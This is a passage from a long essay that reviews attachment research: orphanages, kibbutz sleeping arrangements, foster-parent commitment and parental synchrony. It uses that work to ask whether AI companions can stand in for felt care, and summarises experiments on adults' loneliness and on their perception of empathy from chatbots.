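Tizard and Jill Hodges later traced many of the children to the age of 16. Simply Psychology's *Hodges and Tizard (1989)* gives the original groups as 24 children who were adopted, 15 who returned to their parents and 26 who stayed in the institution. Most of the adopted children became closely attached to their new parents. A smaller share of the children who went home became closely attached to theirs. These parents often had other children and less time, and some had been ambivalent about taking the child back.

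Outside the family, both the adopted and the returned teenagers sought adults' attention more than other teenagers did, got on less well with their peers, and less often had a special friend. A loving adoptive family evidently could not resolve all of these difficulties, although nobody can say whether the nurseries or something earlier caused them.

The children in Tizard's nurseries lacked both affection and continuity of care, so the study can't show which of the two would have helped them. The policy that kept nurses from growing fond of a child also repeatedly moved them away from her. A child can't learn to rely on a nurse who will be in another room next month, however much the nurse cares. The study is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that children need affection as well as stimulation.

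### Friendliness toward strangers

Researchers have since found the overfriendliness of children in the nurseries Tizard studied among children in institutions in many other countries. Psychiatrists now call its severe form disinhibited social engagement disorder. A child with this disorder shows little shyness with strangers, wanders off without checking where her caregiver is, and may leave with someone she has never met.

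The Bucharest team tested this directly when the children were 54 months old. With the caregiver's agreement, a stranger came to the door and asked the child to come with her. Children who had lived in institutions left with the stranger more often than children who had always lived in families. The usual-care group left most often, and the foster care group fell between the other two.

Overfriendliness toward strangers may be useful on a ward where the adults change every day, because a child who charms whoever walks in will get more attention than one who waits for somebody she knows. That would explain why the behavior appears there, but not why it persists in some children long after they have joined a family. Most adopted children become attached to their new parents, yet some of those who do are still overfriendly toward strangers.

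Overfriendliness was also less closely linked to care than withdrawal was. Before the Bucharest trial began, children who got poorer care were more often withdrawn, with few signs of attachment to anyone. Overfriendliness was not related to the quality of care or to how fully children had formed an attachment. Foster care then reduced withdrawal a lot but overfriendliness only modestly. *Attachment disorder symptoms in foster children* notes that more recent research has found both fading after children join a family, so overfriendliness may be less persistent than psychologists once feared.

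A child can be delighted with a new acquaintance whether she is securely attached to her mother or attached to no one. A three-year-old who hugs a talking toy within minutes of unwrapping it may therefore be showing friendliness rather than attachment.

### Nights away from parents

On some Israeli kibbutzim (collective farming communities), children with loving parents and good daytime care slept in a separate children's house. Professional caregivers looked after them during the day, and they spent the late afternoon and evening with their families. *"Children of the Dream" Revisited* (Aviezer, van IJzendoorn and colleagues, 1994) reviews 70 years of this system. At night, a couple of women watched over all the community's children, partly by intercom. Women took turns at this job, usually for a week. A baby who woke up crying might wait some time for someone she hardly knew.

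*Sleeping Out of Home in a Kibbutz Communal Arrangement* (Sagi, van IJzendoorn and colleagues, 1994) compared 23 infants who slept in communal houses with 25 kibbutz infants who slept at home, all aged 14 to 22 months. The groups were similar in temperament, early life events, quality of daytime care and how their mothers played with them. In the Strange Situation, 48% of the communal sleepers were securely attached to their mothers, compared with 80% of those who slept at home.

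That is a large difference, although it amounts to about seven infants. Each kibbutz chose its own sleeping arrangement, so the communities may have differed in ways the researchers didn't measure. But the two groups were alike in so many other ways that the sleeping arrangement is the most likely explanation. Babies who slept away from their mothers had responsive mothers during the day but could not reach them at night, when they were most likely to need them.

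A follow-up supports the same conclusion. Psychologists can classify how a mother thinks about her own childhood attachments, and this classification usually predicts how secure her child is with her. Sagi, van IJzendoorn and colleagues (1997), in *Ecological Constraints for Intergenerational Transmission of Attachment*, found that mother and child matched in 76% of pairs when the child slept at home, but in only 40% when the child slept communally. Mothers seem to need to be present to pass on whatever shapes their children's attachment.

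The kibbutz provides better evidence about felt care than the orphanages do, because these mothers presumably loved their children as much as the other mothers did. As in the still-face procedure, a mother's love did not protect her child from the effects of her absence, which here was repeated every night. This supports the hypothesis that felt care helps by keeping caregivers responsive and present.

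### How far the orphanage analogy goes

Scientists have cited Romania's institutions when warning about AI toys, and some philosophers have used the children raised there as evidence that people need love. Those children lacked both love and responsive care. A baby in the St. Petersburg home before its reforms got a minute or two of response in three hours, whereas a chatbot answers in seconds. None of the institutions had caregivers who responded promptly, suitably and steadily but felt nothing, so their failures don't show that responsiveness without feeling harms a child.

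The improved institutions also don't show that care without feeling is harmless, because the St. Petersburg trainers urged caregivers to be affectionate, and some may have become so. The project does show that paid staff who work shifts and have no family tie to a child can supply much of what the child was missing. If responsive care worked only when it came from a devoted mother, we would expect the training and the new rota to have achieved very little.

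Romania is also an extreme case. In *A new look at the supposed risks of early institutional rearing*, Woodhouse, Miah and Rutter compare long-term studies of children from institutions in Romania, Greece and Hong Kong or mainland China, and call the contrast between the results striking. They ask whether the worst outcomes depend on the severe, all-round deprivation found in Romania. If they do, the Romanian studies are a poor guide even to children in other orphanages, and a worse one to a child who lives with her parents and chats with a toy for half an hour.

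The comparison becomes more apt as a companion replaces people. A short-staffed nursery might put a talking toy in every crib and then cut the night shift. The toy's voice might give some comfort to babies whose crying used to go unanswered for ten minutes, though nobody has tried this, but babies whom a nurse used to pick up would be worse off. So would a child whose parent stops going in at bedtime because the toy is already talking. The kibbutz results make that a reasonable worry even if the child's days are happy, although the toy, unlike the kibbutz night watch, is familiar and quick to answer.

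Research on institutions is also relevant to what happens when a company shuts a companion down. Robertson's work on separated children suggests that losing an attachment figure is painful, but it may not leave a child worse off than never having had one. Hawk and colleagues studied children who had lived with a family for at least nine months before entering a baby home. They expected these children to be behind socially because they had lost the people they were attached to. But in the home with steadier caregivers, these children scored more than a standard deviation higher soon after arriving than children who had never had a family. In the other two homes, the two groups scored about the same.

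The tests measured social skills, not grief, and children who stay longer with their families may differ in other ways. Still, the advantage appeared only in the home where new arrivals could get to know a small number of adults. A child who loses her AI companion would probably also cope better if she already had someone else to go to.

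## Studies that measure what caregivers feel

Nearly all parents are devoted to their children, which makes it hard to tell how that devotion affects the children. Foster parents vary much more. Some hope to adopt the child, while others see fostering as a job that ends in a few months. This variation makes foster care a good place to study whether a caregiver's feelings affect a child in ways that her behavior doesn't explain.

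*Foster Care for Young Children* (Zeanah, Shauffer and Dozier, 2011) describes two unofficial models of fostering in the United States. In one, foster parents keep a child safe, fed and clothed until she moves on. In the other, they love her as if she were their own. Zeanah and colleagues consider the loving model essential for children under about six, who can't understand that a placement is temporary and know only that they need someone fully committed to them.

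A caregiver's feelings could affect a child in three ways. They may change how she behaves, as when a foster mother smiles more readily at a boy she is fond of. They may sustain her care when it is hard, as when she keeps him after a month of broken nights. Or they may affect him in some other way that observers miss when they score her behavior. A machine that responded well and kept running could provide the benefits of the first two, but not the third.

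### The "This Is My Baby" interview

Researchers usually measure foster parents' commitment with "This Is My Baby", an interview Bates and Dozier devised in 1998. Taylor, in *Attachment relationships between foster carers and children*, describes a version with nine questions, including how much the foster parent would miss the child if he left. Researchers score commitment from 1 to 5. Bernard and Dozier (2011), in *This is my baby*, based the score on how much foster parents wanted a lasting relationship with the child and thought of the child as their own. A foster mother who says she would miss the boy for a day or two, but that another child will soon need the bed, would presumably score low.

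Average scores in three earlier studies of young foster children were between 3.3 and 3.5, with a standard deviation of about 1, so foster parents differ. The interview is also used to score foster parents' acceptance of the child as an individual and their awareness of their influence on the child.

The commitment score is an imperfect measure of felt care. Turner, Kainth and colleagues explain that Dozier's idea of commitment includes both emotional investment in the child and commitment to an enduring relationship. A single score can't distinguish tenderness from a firm intention to stay. Foster parents also have reasons to sound devoted when a researcher asks.

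### Feelings that show

Bernard and Dozier filmed 70 foster parents playing with children aged 9 to 28 months and rated how much delight the adults showed in the child. The more committed foster parents showed more delight. Commitment therefore seems visible to the child, though a charming child may inspire both the delight and the commitment.

Researchers can't make parents love their children less, but they can ask parents to hide what they feel. Waters, Karnilowicz and colleagues (2020), in *Keep It to Yourself?*, studied this with 107 parents, nearly half of them fathers, and their children aged 7 to 11. Each parent first gave a speech and answered questions in front of two evaluators who frowned and shook their heads. The researchers then told half of the parents, chosen at random, to show no emotion in their face or voice when they rejoined their child, and told the other half to act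 naturally. Each parent and child spent six minutes discussing something they often argued about, then built a Lego model together, then played.

The children did not know their parents had been told to hide their feelings, but their behavior changed about as much as their parents' did. Raters who did not know which parents were hiding their feelings scored warmth during the discussion on a scale from 1 to 5. Parents and children in the hiding group averaged 2.0, compared with 3.1 in the other group, a difference of about one standard deviation. They also seemed less engaged with each other.

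Sensors on parent and child tracked a brief interval in each heartbeat that shortens under stress. When mothers hid their feelings, their readings predicted their children's readings half a minute later, as if the children were catching their stress. The researchers found no such link when mothers acted naturally. When fathers hid their feelings, the children's readings predicted the fathers' readings, and not the other way around. Nobody had predicted this, and neither pattern appeared during the Lego task or free play, so both findings need to be replicated.

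The result of the Lego task looks at first like evidence of a further route. In *Not in Front of the Kids* (Karnilowicz, Waters and Mendes, 2019), raters scored the same families' warmth from 1 to 9 while the child told the parent how to build a house. The table shows how much lower or higher the scores were when parents hid their feelings.

| | Parent's warmth | Child's warmth |
|---|---|---|
| **Mothers and their children** | 1.2 lower (not significant) | 1.5 lower |
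| **Fathers and their children** | 2.5 lower | 0.1 higher (not significant) |

Children of mothers who hid their feelings were less warm, and the simplest explanation is that they were responding to their mothers' behavior. The children's warmth closely tracked their mothers' visible warmth. The drop in the mothers' own warmth was not significant, but it was nearly as large as the children's, and with about 50 mothers a real drop of that size could easily miss significance. The non-significant result therefore doesn't show that the children sensed something the raters couldn't see.

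An earlier experiment with adults supports this explanation. Butler and colleagues asked pairs of women who had never met to discuss an emotional film. Women whose partner was hiding her feelings felt less rapport with her, and the partner's lower responsiveness, as rated by observers, partly explained this.

These experiments are weaker evidence about AI companions than they may seem. All the parents had been through the same stressful speech, and only the instruction to hide their feelings differed, so the results show the effects of hiding feelings. The parents also had to hide their affection along with their stress, which made the task a mild version of the still face. Hiding feelings takes effort and distracts people from the person they are talking to, a problem that a companion with no feelings would not have.

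### Feelings that keep a caregiver going

Dozier and Lindhiem (2006), in *This Is My Child*, interviewed the foster mothers in 84 mother-child pairs, with children between five months and five years old. Placements with more committed foster mothers were more likely to end in adoption or become long-term. We would expect this if affection helps people keep going through the bad months.

However, the interviewers ask foster parents whether they want a lasting relationship with the child, so the study partly shows that people who want to keep a child tend to do so. It doesn't show that they keep the child out of fondness rather than a sense of duty.

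Foster mothers who had already fostered many children were less committed. Taylor suggests that experienced foster parents may protect themselves from the grief of repeated partings, much as the staff in St. Petersburg did. If so, a system that keeps moving children on may weaken the commitment that would lead someone to keep them.

The evidence is thinner for teenagers. Taylor interviewed 46 people fostering 12- to 18-year-olds and found no reliable link between their commitment and how well the placement was going. More committed foster parents tended to have had the teenager for longer, but the correlation (.28) fell just short of statistical significance, and Taylor had calculated that the study needed 76 participants. The study also included only placements that had lasted at least six months, so if weak commitment ends placements early, it would have missed many of the relevant cases.

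In *Against the odds*, Oke, Rostill-Brookes and Larkin (2011) explored what family, commitment and belonging meant to foster parents whose placements of teenagers had unexpectedly succeeded. Accounts like these suggest how a person might keep going with a difficult teenager, but they can't show that foster parents who gave up had cared less.

### Commitment and how children fare

In *Foster parents' emotional investment and their young foster children's socio-emotional functioning*, Jacobsen, Brabrand and colleagues followed the foster children of 60 foster parents from age two to three. At two, the children of more committed foster parents had fewer problems such as aggression and defiance, even after the researchers accounted for the foster parents' acceptance of the child and awareness of their own influence. A year later that link was weaker, and acceptance was the better predictor, but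 of different problems: children whose foster parents had been more accepting had less trouble with things like sleep, eating and mood. The foster parents filled in the questionnaires about the children's problems, and fonder foster parents may have noticed fewer of them.

In 2005 Ackerman and Dozier avoided that problem by using puppets to interview the children. They followed 39 children who stayed with the same foster parent from age two to five. Those with more accepting foster parents came to describe themselves more positively, and neither the children's IQ nor their behavior problems explained the link.

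Easier children may also attract more commitment. Dozier and Lindhiem found that foster mothers were more committed to children who had arrived younger, so something about the child or the timing affects how attached the adult becomes. A University of Delaware thesis, *Caregiver commitment to foster children*, examined whether commitment affects children's behavior or the reverse. The researchers assessed 102 caregiver-child pairs and reassessed 76 of them after 11 months. Commitment and behavior were related at the first assessment but not at the second. After controlling for earlier scores, the researchers found that neither predicted the other at the second assessment, but both had barely changed, so there was little change to predict.

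Research on foster parents' stress has the same difficulty. *Foster children's behavioral development and foster parent stress* reports that children's problems predicted foster parents' later stress, but not the reverse. *A Systematic Review on Foster Parents' Psychological Adjustment and Parenting Style*, however, describes a study in which foster parents' stress and sensitivity predicted children's later anxiety and low mood, and not the other way round. The influence probably runs in both directions. A stressed foster parent may still love the child dearly, so these studies provide only indirect evidence about affection.

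The Delaware thesis found no link between commitment and how children behaved in the Strange Situation. This counts somewhat against the idea that felt care makes children secure, but the study could easily have missed a modest effect. Even if all 102 children took part, it had more than a one-in-four chance of missing a correlation of .25, which is the strength of the link between sensitivity and security. Sensitivity did predict security in a study of 76 foster children that Garcia Quiroga and Hamilton-Giachritsis describe. The evidence that the adult's behavior matters for attachment in foster care is therefore stronger than the evidence that the adult's commitment does.

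The most useful study would compare foster parents who respond equally well but differ in commitment, and measure how the children are doing some years later. Researchers don't seem to have done this. Dubois-Comtois and colleagues came fairly close in 2015, when they measured both commitment and the quality of interaction in 83 Canadian foster families. Children with more committed foster parents were better adjusted, and those whose interactions went better had fewer behavior problems. But the researchers measured everything at about the same time, so their results don't cover later adjustment.

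### Hearts, hormones and brains

The psychologist Ruth Feldman has proposed that a bond involves the bodies of parent and child as well as their behavior. According to *What's in a Moment*, her theory of biobehavioral synchrony says that their heart rhythms, hormone levels and brain activity become correlated through repeated interaction. *Inter-brain synchrony during mother–infant interactive parenting in 3–4-month-old infants* lists four levels of synchrony: behavior, the autonomic nervous system (which regulates heart rate), hormones and the brain.

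*New Frontiers in Heart Rate Variability and Social Coherence Research* reports that Feldman found mothers and babies who are face to face adapt their heart rhythms to each other in less than a second. The match is closer when their social behavior is also coordinated.

Brain scans suggest that mothers who respond in step with their babies may also feel differently about them. *Interpersonal Synchrony in the Context of Caregiver-Child Interactions* describes a study in which mothers watched scenes involving infants. Mothers who were more in step with their babies showed more activity in the nucleus accumbens, a region involved in reward, while intrusive mothers showed more activity in the amygdala, which is involved in fear and vigilance. A scan is a rough guide to what someone feels, but the result fits the idea that people who enjoy a baby also tend to respond to him well.

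A mother's feelings and heartbeat can affect a baby across the table only through something that reaches him, such as her voice, face or movements. Much of the synchrony between them could therefore come from behavior too quick or subtle for ordinary scoring, which would be another case of feelings showing unintentionally. Their hearts may also speed up together because both are enjoying the same game. Synchrony is not always a sign that things are going well, since the children in the concealment experiment were in sync with mothers who were hiding stress.

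How stress passes from parent to child is still unclear. In *Little evidence for a role of facial mimicry*, Blasberg, Kanske and Engert (2025) tested whether children copy their parents' expressions and then feel the emotions that go with them. In their study, 77 teenagers watched their mother or father go through a stressful task, and copying expressions explained little of how the stress was passed on.

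Another finding leaves more room for caregivers to affect children's attachment through something other than behavior. In 2001 Dozier and colleagues reported that the way foster mothers think about their own childhood attachments predicts how secure their foster children are, as it does in birth families. Shared genes can't explain this. In birth families, observed sensitivity accounts for only part of the link, and researchers call the rest the transmission gap. But behavior that a short film doesn't capture might explain the gap, and a woman's state of mind about her own parents is not the same as affection for the child in her care.

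### What a machine without a body cannot supply

A chatbot can take part in the behavioral side of synchrony by matching a child's timing and answering in a suitable tone. But it has no heart, hormones or skin, which is a serious lack for a newborn. *Pre-emptive Intervention for Autism Spectrum Disorder* notes that lying against a parent's skin improves a baby's glucose and oxygen levels and calms the nervous system. *New policies on skin-to-skin contact warrant an oxytocin-based perspective* adds that mother and baby stimulate each other's release of oxytocin, a hormone involved in birth, nursing and bonding. When twins lie on their mother's chest together, one breast can cool one twin while the other warms the second.

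Zeanah and colleagues hold that infants need substantial physical contact with an adult to form and keep an attachment. Engineers could build a warm, soft robot, and the monkeys' surrogate with the vibrating heartbeat was a crude step in that direction. But the baby's touch could not release oxytocin in a robot, so the exchange would go only one way.

Having no body is a different shortcoming from having no feelings. A mother's body can warm one twin and cool the other without her deciding to do so or feeling tender. A nurse who isn't especially fond of a baby could still warm him by holding him against her skin, but someone who adored him couldn't do that over the phone. The research on touch is therefore a reason not to rely on a bodiless companion for a baby, but it doesn't show that the baby needs to be loved. A companion's lack of a body matters less to an adult, who may have good friends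 she knows mainly by phone.

### Could a company's guarantee replace commitment?

If affection helps mainly by keeping a caregiver in a child's life, a company might provide the same continuity by contract. It could promise to run an AI companion until the child is 18, set aside money to pay for it, and agree to preserve the companion's memory and personality. Companies have changed or shut down companion apps that people relied on, so a binding promise would be an improvement, but nobody has tested how it would affect a child.

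The nearest comparison is between foster parents and group homes. Youth Law Center's *Study Reveals Greater Commitment of Foster Parents* (2015) reports that foster parents show greater commitment to young people than providers of every type of group care. An organization can keep a bed for a teenager for years without any staff member expecting to attend her graduation. An AI companion would have one advantage over a group home, where staff change between shifts, because she could have the same companion all the time.

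A guarantee would still be narrower than commitment, because it covers only what the people who wrote it thought of. A committed foster mother also deals with what nobody foresaw, such as a diagnosis, an expulsion from school or a court date. She can notice that the child now needs something different from her and change her life to provide it, which a company could fail to do while keeping every term of its contract.

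A three-year-old also can't take comfort from a contract guaranteeing that her companion will stay. She can only find out each day whether it is still there, just as she can only learn what a foster parent intends by whether the parent stays. For a child this young, a guarantee that the company kept might therefore do much of what commitment does to keep a caregiver present.

Companies could also plan for the day a service ends. When a foster child has to move, Zeanah and colleagues recommend that the child get to know the new caregivers gradually and stay in contact with the old ones. A company that can't promise to keep a companion running for 15 years could at least promise months of notice and a gradual ending, so that the child's family has time to take over the bedtime conversations.

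## Experiments on whether adults feel cared for by an AI

Suppose a woman tells her sister that she has lost her job, and her sister texts back that she is so sorry and knows how much the job meant. Both the words and the thought that her sister is sad for her may comfort her. If she then learned that an app had written the message, only the words could still comfort her. Psychologists have turned this situation into an experiment, which is the cleanest test available of whether perceived care matters to adults.

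### Perceived responsiveness

The psychologist Harry Reis and colleagues study what makes people feel close to their partners. Their main idea is perceived partner responsiveness, which *Mind the Gap* describes as the feeling that a partner understands, validates and cares about the most important parts of oneself. People who see their partners this way tend to be in better moods, have happier relationships and find more meaning in life.

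*Adult attachment and relationship satisfaction among young adults* describes a questionnaire in which people rate how far they agree with 12 statements about their partner. Someone whose partner was a chatbot could truthfully agree with "My partner responds to my needs in a timely way", but she would have less reason to say that it values her or cares for her. The total score therefore mixes judgments about what the partner does with beliefs about what the partner feels. This matters a great deal for AI companions, though it hardly matters for married couples, because a spouse's actions and feelings usually go together.

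Researchers who study AI often divide empathy into three parts. Cognitive empathy is recognizing what someone feels, affective empathy is feeling it too, and motivational empathy is caring about the person and wanting to help. A machine with no feelings could have at most cognitive empathy, though it can produce sentences that express all three.

### The same reply with two labels

Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024), in *AI can help people feel heard*, asked participants to describe a difficult situation in their lives. Each participant then received a reply from either another person or Bing Chat, Microsoft's chatbot at the time. Separately, the researchers varied whether participants were told the reply came from a human or an AI, so some labels were false.

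Bing Chat's replies made people feel more heard than human replies did, but people felt less heard when they thought an AI had written to them. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* reports that when the replies were labeled truthfully, people felt equally heard by both. The chatbot's better wording offset the effect of knowing that an AI had written the reply. However, the human writers were strangers, and a friend who knew the whole story might have made people feel more heard than either did.

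In *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, Rubin, Li and colleagues (2025) ran nine studies with 6,282 participants and had an AI write every reply. In the first study, people described a recent emotional experience and waited 60 seconds for an answer. Some believed an AI was writing it, and others believed another participant was. Those who believed a human had answered rated the reply as 0.34 standard deviations more empathic and reported 0.43 standard deviations more mutual warmth, trust and energy.

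An effect of 0.34 is modest. If we picked one person at random from each group, the one who believed a human wrote the answer would give the higher rating about 60 times in 100. *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)* (Zhao, 2025), done for a university class with a newer model, found a somewhat larger effect of 0.47 among 272 people. Its participants found the answer very empathic even when they thought an AI wrote it, rating it 8.5 out of 10 on average, compared with 9.2 when they thought a human did.

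The label changed people's feelings as well as their ratings. Across the nine studies, replies that people attributed to a human evoked more positive emotions and fewer negative ones than replies they attributed to an AI. The result held across different language models, reply lengths and delays. When people thought their partner was human but suspected that AI had helped with the reply, they found the reply less empathic and supportive.

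In *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues (2026) had 492 people work through a text version of the Fast Friends Procedure, a set of exchanges psychologists use to make strangers feel close quickly. The answers came from either real people or a language model. In emotional conversations, participants felt closer to the AI than to the humans, but only if the researchers had told them the AI was human.

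### What the label changes

These experiments separate feeling from behavior, which the research on parents, foster parents and orphanage staff could rarely do. In Rubin's studies, a computer wrote the replies to both groups, and one group, chosen at random, was told that the writer was human. Since no one with feelings wrote the replies, felt care could not have caused the difference between the groups. It must have come from what people believed about the writer, even though the belief that the writer was human was false.

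The word "AI" changes several of a reader's beliefs at once, which makes it hard to tell which one affects people's ratings. A reader may assume that a machine is less reliable, made no effort, or sends everyone the same thing. *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* reports an experiment in which people rated medical advice as 0.27 standard deviations more empathic and 0.28 standard deviations more reliable when they thought it came from a human rather than an AI. Some of the difference in empathy ratings may therefore come from a general distrust of AI.

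Rubin and colleagues have better evidence that caring in particular matters. They had the AI write some replies that stressed understanding, some that stressed shared feeling and some that stressed concern. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *It Feels Like AI Understands, But Do We Care?*, replies that stressed understanding seemed almost equally empathic whether people thought a human or an AI had written them. The other two kinds seemed more empathic if people thought a human had written them. This makes sense, because an AI can accurately write "you sound worn out", but "my heart aches for you" is untrue if the writer has no feelings. If people had been reacting to a general distrust of AI, all three kinds of reply should have seemed less empathic when people thought an AI had written them.

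A sharper test would tell all participants that a human had written the reply. Half would be told that the writer had been moved by their story, and the other half that she was answering dozens of these for money and had barely read it. This would vary perceived care while everyone still believed the writer was human.

The label also seems to matter less to people who are not looking for comfort. In *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026) asked outsiders to rate advice written for someone facing a breakup. In the first of their two experiments, with 641 people, raters preferred the AI's advice to human advice, and the label had no statistically significant effect. Raters scored the author's motivation to engage with empathy at 4.13 out of 5 when the AI's advice was labelled as AI and 4.32 when it was labelled as human, a small difference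 in the expected direction.

One reason may be that many raters paid little attention to the label. Festor and colleagues had to drop 288 of the original 931 participants for failing to recall their instructions correctly. Onlookers also have less reason to mind who wrote the advice, because they can judge whether it is kind and sensible without needing anyone to care about them. Someone heartbroken may want to be cared about, so studies of onlookers probably understate how much the label matters to people in distress.

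The benefits of confiding may depend less on whether people think the listener is human. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* describes research in which people talked about their emotions for 25 minutes with a partner they believed to be either a human or an AI, and benefited in several ways in both cases. Putting a problem into words may help by itself, and an AI that asks good questions can get someone to do it.

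Researchers do not seem to have run a label experiment that lasted for days or weeks. Testing one reply to one sad story can't show whether the gap would shrink as people get used to an AI that answers well, or grow once the novelty has gone and they want somebody who remembers them because they matter.

### Which source people choose

Rubin and colleagues offered participants an immediate reply from an AI or a later one from a person. Many chose to wait, which suggests that they cared who answered. Those who waited expected a person to understand them better, share their feelings and care more. Those who picked the AI mostly wanted a fast answer or were curious. Some participants even waited for a human who would read their story but not reply, so they apparently wanted another person to know what had happened to them.

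In *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026) removed the wait and truthfully told people which replies came from humans and which from AI. In their first study, 152 people imagined themselves in 20 painful situations, such as arriving at their parents' house to find their father had died. Each time, they chose a reply from a deck marked "HUMAN" or one marked "AI". They chose the human deck 57% of the time, yet they rated the AI's replies almost a point higher on a seven-point scale and thought more effort had gone into them.

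The human writers in that study were five student research assistants, which might explain their poor ratings. But a later study used highly rated human replies, including some by trained crisis responders, and another used events from participants' own lives. Wenger and colleagues report the same pattern across all four studies.

People thus seem to want something from a human reply besides its wording. But the preference is weak. A quarter of the people in the first study chose the AI most of the time, and some of the others may have picked the human deck out of habit or dislike of AI. The replies were also one-time messages from strangers, and the preference might be much stronger if people were choosing between a chatbot and their own sister.

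### Fifteen minutes with an AI companion

People's ratings of a message are weak evidence of whether they feel less alone. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024) measured loneliness directly, on a 100-point scale, before and after people spent 15 minutes on one of five activities. The companion was Jessie, a chatbot that ran on GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model.

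| Activity | People | Loneliness before | Loneliness after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatting with an AI companion | 54 | 33.5 | 26.8 |
| Chatting with the AI while believing it was human | 32 | 42.7 | 32.8 |
| Chatting with another participant | 46 | 38.4 | 31.3 |
| Watching YouTube | 37 | 31.9 | 28.8 |
| Doing nothing | 58 | 41.2 | 46.1 |

All three kinds of conversation reduced loneliness, and the AI helped about as much as a human stranger. YouTube had no statistically significant effect, and people who did nothing grew lonelier. Only 54 people talked to the AI companion and 46 to a stranger, so a moderate difference between the two could easily have gone undetected. The researchers excluded about half of the 601 people they recruited, mostly for failing a confusing comprehension question, but the results were similar with those people included.

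In the second row, loneliness fell more among people who thought Jessie was human. This is poor evidence about what that belief adds, even though the study resembles a label experiment, because the analysis included only the 37% of the deception group who believed Jessie was human. These believers may have been more trusting than the rest, or may have had better conversations. They also started out lonelier, which left more room to improve.

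In a second experiment, 314 people talked to a more advanced Jessie for 15 minutes a day for a week. This version ran on GPT-4 and remembered earlier conversations. Loneliness averaged 36.6 before each session and 30.7 afterwards. The drop was largest on the first day and roughly constant after that.

Much of each day's relief from loneliness was gone by the next day, and the benefit did not build up over the week. Loneliness declined slowly from day to day, but it also declined among 362 people who only answered the daily questions. More people dropped out of the chatbot group than the comparison group (23% against 14%), but correcting for this did not change the results.

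De Freitas and colleagues then investigated why the conversations helped. They randomly assigned 1,381 people to one of three GPT-4 chatbots: the friendly Jessie, a capable assistant that showed no emotion, or a limited one that could do little except arithmetic, grammar and unit conversion. Loneliness fell by 8.7 points with Jessie and 2.1 with the assistant, and did not fall with the limited chatbot.

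People also rated how much the chatbot made them feel heard, meaning that it seemed to understand them and to receive what they said with attention, empathy and respect. Jessie averaged 71 out of 100, the assistant 25 and the limited chatbot 12. Feeling heard accounted for at least twice as much of Jessie's advantage as conversational competence did.

This supports the idea that perceived care eases loneliness, but doesn't prove it. The experiment randomized which chatbot people used, not whether they felt heard, so people who cheered up for some other reason may have rated Jessie more generously. Warmth was also not the only difference between Jessie and the two assistants. Every message from the assistants carried a notice that an AI system had generated it, while Jessie had a human name and no such notice.

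### Two weeks with a chatbot or a fellow student

Ruo-Ning Li, Dunigan Folk and colleagues at the University of British Columbia (UBC) tested whether daily contact has a more lasting effect. They randomly assigned 296 first-semester students to one of three activities for two weeks (UBC, *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*, 2026). Some texted a randomly chosen fellow student every day, some texted a chatbot called Sam, and the rest wrote one sentence a day in a journal. The students completed a standard loneliness questionnaire before the study and again on day 15.

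The researchers designed the chatbot Sam to be an ideal friend who listened, validated feelings and checked in, but loneliness fell by only about 2% among students who texted it, the same as among those who kept a journal. It fell by about 9% among those who texted another student, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. Students did report less negative mood right after chatting with Sam than after writing in the journal.

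This result can be reconciled with the Harvard experiments. De Freitas and colleagues measured loneliness within minutes of a conversation and found relief that did not build over a week. The UBC team measured it at the end of two weeks and found no lasting change from the chatbot. Both results would follow if a companion eased people's loneliness for an evening but left them about as lonely the next day.

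Sam did worse than the human partners even though its messages showed much more empathy, which the researchers measured by using a language model to score about 2,000 daily conversations. But students showed less empathy toward Sam than toward each other. Li suggests that people also need to give support to feel that they matter. If so, a student's belief that her partner has feelings may affect her loneliness by letting her believe both that he cares about her and that her own kindness does him some good.

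The human partners had other advantages, however. Petrova (2026) points out in *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness* that the pairs had met briefly in person before they began texting, and that a fellow student can invite you to a study group. They were also going through the same upheaval at the same university. After the study, 33% of the human pairs kept chatting, compared with 14% of the students who had Sam, and some of the human pairs exchanged contact details. The chance of making a friend nearby has value beyond the messages themselves, even if that person never says anything especially sympathetic.

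De Freitas also criticizes the study because the human pairs met in person, and adds that it is unclear whether Sam remembered earlier conversations. Li has since told Hepburn, in *Who Reduces Loneliness Better*, that Sam could pick up a topic from days before. The in-person meeting is the more serious problem, and a better comparison would either have the human pairs meet only online or introduce every student to someone in person before the texting began.

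The study also provides little evidence about the people for whom companies most often recommend companions. Most of the students in it were not very lonely at the start, and a campus is full of people to talk to. Elizabeth Dunn, the senior author, suggests that a chatbot might do more for isolated people such as the elderly. For a widower who goes weeks without seeing anyone, the realistic alternative to Sam may be the journal.

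### What belief adds for adults

Adults get more from a message when they believe a human wrote it, probably in part because they believe that somebody cares. In one-time exchanges the gain is about a third of a standard deviation, and better wording can cancel it out. That figure comes from messages supposedly written by strangers, who had little reason to care much. Believing that one's husband cares might matter far more, and learning that he didn't would hurt more than learning that a stranger was a chatbot.

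Adults can also feel cared for by an AI without believing that it cares. The people who gave Jessie 71 out of 100 for making them feel heard knew they were using a chatbot. In *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes* (2026), almost all the people interviewed called AI empathy a simulation, and one said that you "fake yourself into believing" in it because that is more comforting. People similarly cry at films while knowing that nobody has died. Perceived care thus includes both an impression of being cared for and a considered belief about whether the AI cares. Good wording can create the impression but usually can't convince people that the AI cares. The label experiments measure what happens when the belief changes and the impression stays much the same.

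None of this carries over to a young baby, who presumably holds no such belief and can't read a label. A baby wouldn't judge a machine less favorably for being a machine, as adults do, but the machine would also lose an advantage it has with adults. A chatbot's kind words can comfort adults partly because they understand the words and because people who cared about them have said similar things. A three-month-old has neither the language nor the history, so a companion would have to soothe her by what it did, and the success of chatbots with adults isn't evidence that it could.

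## Adults who use AI companions for weeks or months

After talking to the same AI companion every evening for six months, a person may depend on it or be bored with it, and may see friends less than before. A volunteer who gets one kind message in an experiment hasn't had time for these changes. To study longer use, researchers have interviewed long-term users, run trials lasting several weeks, and surveyed the same users a year apart.

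### Four signs of attachment

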